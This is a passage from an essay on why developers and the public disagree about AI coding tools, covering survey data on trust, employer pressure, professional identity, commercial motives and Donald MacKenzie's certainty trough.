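Andrej Karpathy offered a different explanation in April 2026. He wrote that some people had tried a free version of ChatGPT the year before and still judged AI by it, while others paid for the latest agents and used them professionally for programming, mathematics or research, where progress had been enormous. He thought the two groups were talking past each other, according to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*.

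His example was ChatGPT's voice mode, which people had filmed failing at silly questions. Willison (2026) pointed out that it ran on a much older and weaker model than the rest of the product, with a knowledge cutoff of April 2024. Few users would guess this, since a model that talks seems more advanced than one that types. Someone who tried voice mode in the spring of 2026 would reasonably have believed it was the state of the art.

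Some survey data fit Karpathy's account. In April 2026 about four in ten of Stack Overflow's respondents were not using agents, so their opinions must have rested on other tools or on what they had read. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 49% of daily users trusted AI in 2025, compared with 30% of weekly users. Practice with current tools may build trust, but people who already trust a tool will also use it more. An experiment could separate these effects by giving a random half of a group of sceptics paid access to a leading agent for a few months, then asking the whole group again whether they trust AI.

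Old versions can't be the whole explanation, however. In 2025, 56% of developers in India trusted AI tools, against 28% in the United States and 22% in Germany, though all of them could buy the same products. Differences in work, job markets or how people in each country answer questionnaires may account for the gap. Experienced developers, who can presumably find out which version is newest, distrusted AI more than their juniors did. The anger on Reddit didn't fade as the models improved, either. The toxic share in the dedicated communities rose from 24.3% in 2023 to 30.3% in 2024 and has stayed close to that since. If people there object mainly to what AI does to artists' livelihoods, better models would strengthen their objection.

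Karpathy's second point, that people use the tools for different things, is better supported by data. The trials of speed found that AI saved a lot of time on some jobs and lost time on others. Developers also choose where to use it. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, they used AI mainly to generate code in areas they knew (67%) and to debug (61%), but only 20% used it to deploy, operate or repair systems that customers relied on. A programmer who builds web pages and one who keeps a bank's servers running may disagree about AI because each is accurately describing a different job.

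People also want help with some tasks more than others. In a small field study, *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Their average rating was 4.50 for AI helping with monotonous tasks and 3.29 for its usefulness in creative ones. The lowest average, 2.91, was for AI making them feel more fulfilled. These participants would have agreed with Ptacek about boilerplate but might have agreed with his friends about the part of the job they enjoyed, so they were neither for nor against AI overall.

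### Pressure from employers

People who have to use a tool may judge it more harshly than people who chose it. In *Navigating AI in the Workplace*, a 2026 survey of American workers of all kinds by SHRM, an association of human resources managers, 45% of entry-level and early-career professionals said they felt pressure to use AI. Executives may not notice the resentment. Keum and Wang cite a Boston Consulting Group survey in which 76% of executives thought their employees were enthusiastic about AI, while 31% of employees said they were.

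The AIDE Institute, which tracks how companies adopt AI, compared 4,278 Glassdoor reviews that discuss AI at S&P 500 companies with its own ratings of what those companies say about AI and what they do with it. At companies whose leaders talked about AI more than they delivered, 27.5% of the reviews were negative about AI. The share was 12.6% where both talk and delivery were strong, and 7.2% where delivery exceeded talk. Axios quotes the communications strategist Chuck Gose, who thinks employees have always punished "undelivered hype and broken promises".

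This is the most direct evidence that overselling provokes a backlash among the people who have to use the product. AIDE warns that it found only an association, and that bad management could produce both the boasting and the complaints. Reviewers who were negative about AI gave their senior leaders an average of 2.04 out of 5, while those who were positive gave 3.34. Some people who write that AI is useless may mainly be fed up with the person who told them to use it. Complaints about incentives and complaints about the tools do seem to occur together. In the posts about AI slop that Baltes and colleagues coded, sarcasm appeared most often alongside those two themes.

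### Professional identity

Some programmers say that AI is spoiling their craft, a loss that speed tests would not measure. In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), many of the practitioners interviewed saw writing software as part of their identity, and AI had taken over the work they were proudest of. One wondered whether he could "stand behind it once it has made it". The threat seems to differ with experience. *Role and Identity Work of Software Engineering Professionals* (2026) describes interviews with 11 engineers at one large organisation. Juniors feared losing ownership of their work, while seniors feared losing control over code they would have to answer for.

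Larger changes in the working day may add to this. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), engineers reported that when they program with AI, they talk to colleagues less, reach deep concentration less often and feel less in control of the code. More experienced engineers reported bigger differences. This could help explain why experienced developers distrust AI most, but they may just be better at spotting its mistakes. To tell these explanations apart, a study could show developers of all ages the same AI-written code changes, some with known faults, and check whether those who distrusted AI most also found the most faults.

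The interviews are good evidence that many programmers feel this way, but not that the feeling makes anyone call the tools useless. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed people who develop software with AI. Of those surveyed, 93.1% said that AI had at some point solved a problem for them in a way they did not understand, and 87.1% preferred working alongside it to handing over the whole job. 99.1% had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Even so, 64.9% of those who could answer the question thought that what they spent on AI was worth it.

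### Commercial interest

Many of the most vocal participants earn money from their position. AI companies sell the tools, consultants sell advice on adopting them, and newsletter writers on both sides have subscribers who expect a particular view. Stack Overflow has financial interests on both sides. It sells its archive of answers to AI developers, but it markets itself as a "trusted human intelligence layer", so a headline about developers distrusting AI is good advertising. It publishes the individual survey responses, which lets outsiders such as Our World in Data recalculate the results.

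These interests are real, but their effect on the dispute is less well measured than that of any other explanation. Financial interest doesn't reliably predict what a source reports. Anthropic published a trial in which its own kind of product failed to save a significant amount of time, and Sanfilippo praised the tools while hoping that AI would fail as a business. A commercial motive is a good reason to check how someone got a number, but not to ignore it. Commercial motives also can't explain the opinions of thousands of programmers who have nothing to sell.

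### The certainty trough

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, proposed a more general explanation for disputes of this kind. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, he described how confidence in a missile's accuracy varied with a person's distance from the work. The engineers who produced the accuracy figures had doubts because they knew how many assumptions the figures relied on. Test flights, for example, did not follow the routes that missiles would take in a war. Officers and officials who were committed to the missile but had not produced the figures were much more confident. People outside the programme, such as supporters of bomber aircraft, were the most doubtful. On a graph of uncertainty against distance, the middle group forms a dip, which MacKenzie called the certainty trough.

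MacKenzie's curve fits some episodes in the dispute over language models very well. In the Erdős episode, the mathematician Mark Sellke worded GPT-5's result carefully, and Kevin Weil, an executive, overstated it. METR's staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged their own speed, were the most cautious group in its survey. Company leaders, who commit their firms to AI and see the results mostly in reports, write about it more favourably than their staff do.

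Before METR's first trial, however, machine-learning specialists predicted that AI tools would save more time than the developers expected, but the tools slowed the developers down. The people closest to the technology were more confident in it than its users, which is the reverse of what the trough implies. One possible reason is that building a model and measuring its usefulness are different kinds of work. A machine-learning specialist may know all about how a model is trained but very little about maintaining a ten-year-old code base. MacKenzie's engineers had produced the accuracy figures themselves, so their counterparts for coding tools are the people who run the trials.

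People can also become attached to what they build. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen objected to MacKenzie's curve in a 2005 study of climate modellers. She found that some of them were less alert to their models' weaknesses than scientists who worked with observations. The modellers had spent years of their careers on the models and had reason to defend them in public. The same is true of employees of AI companies, many of whom also own shares.

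The far end of the curve is also hard to apply here. MacKenzie's outsiders were uncertain whether the missiles were as accurate as their supporters said. Someone who posts that language models are and always will be useless doubts the companies' claims, as the curve predicts, but holds the opposite view as confidently as any executive holds theirs.

No survey has properly tested MacKenzie's idea on language models, because existing surveys measure whether people like or trust AI, not how sure they are. A better survey would ask AI researchers, people who run trials, managers, daily users and people who refuse the tools to predict the result of an unpublished experiment. Each person would give a range that they were 90% sure contained the answer. If MacKenzie is right, managers and committed users would give the narrowest ranges. Once the result came out, the people running the survey could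 also check whose ranges had missed it.
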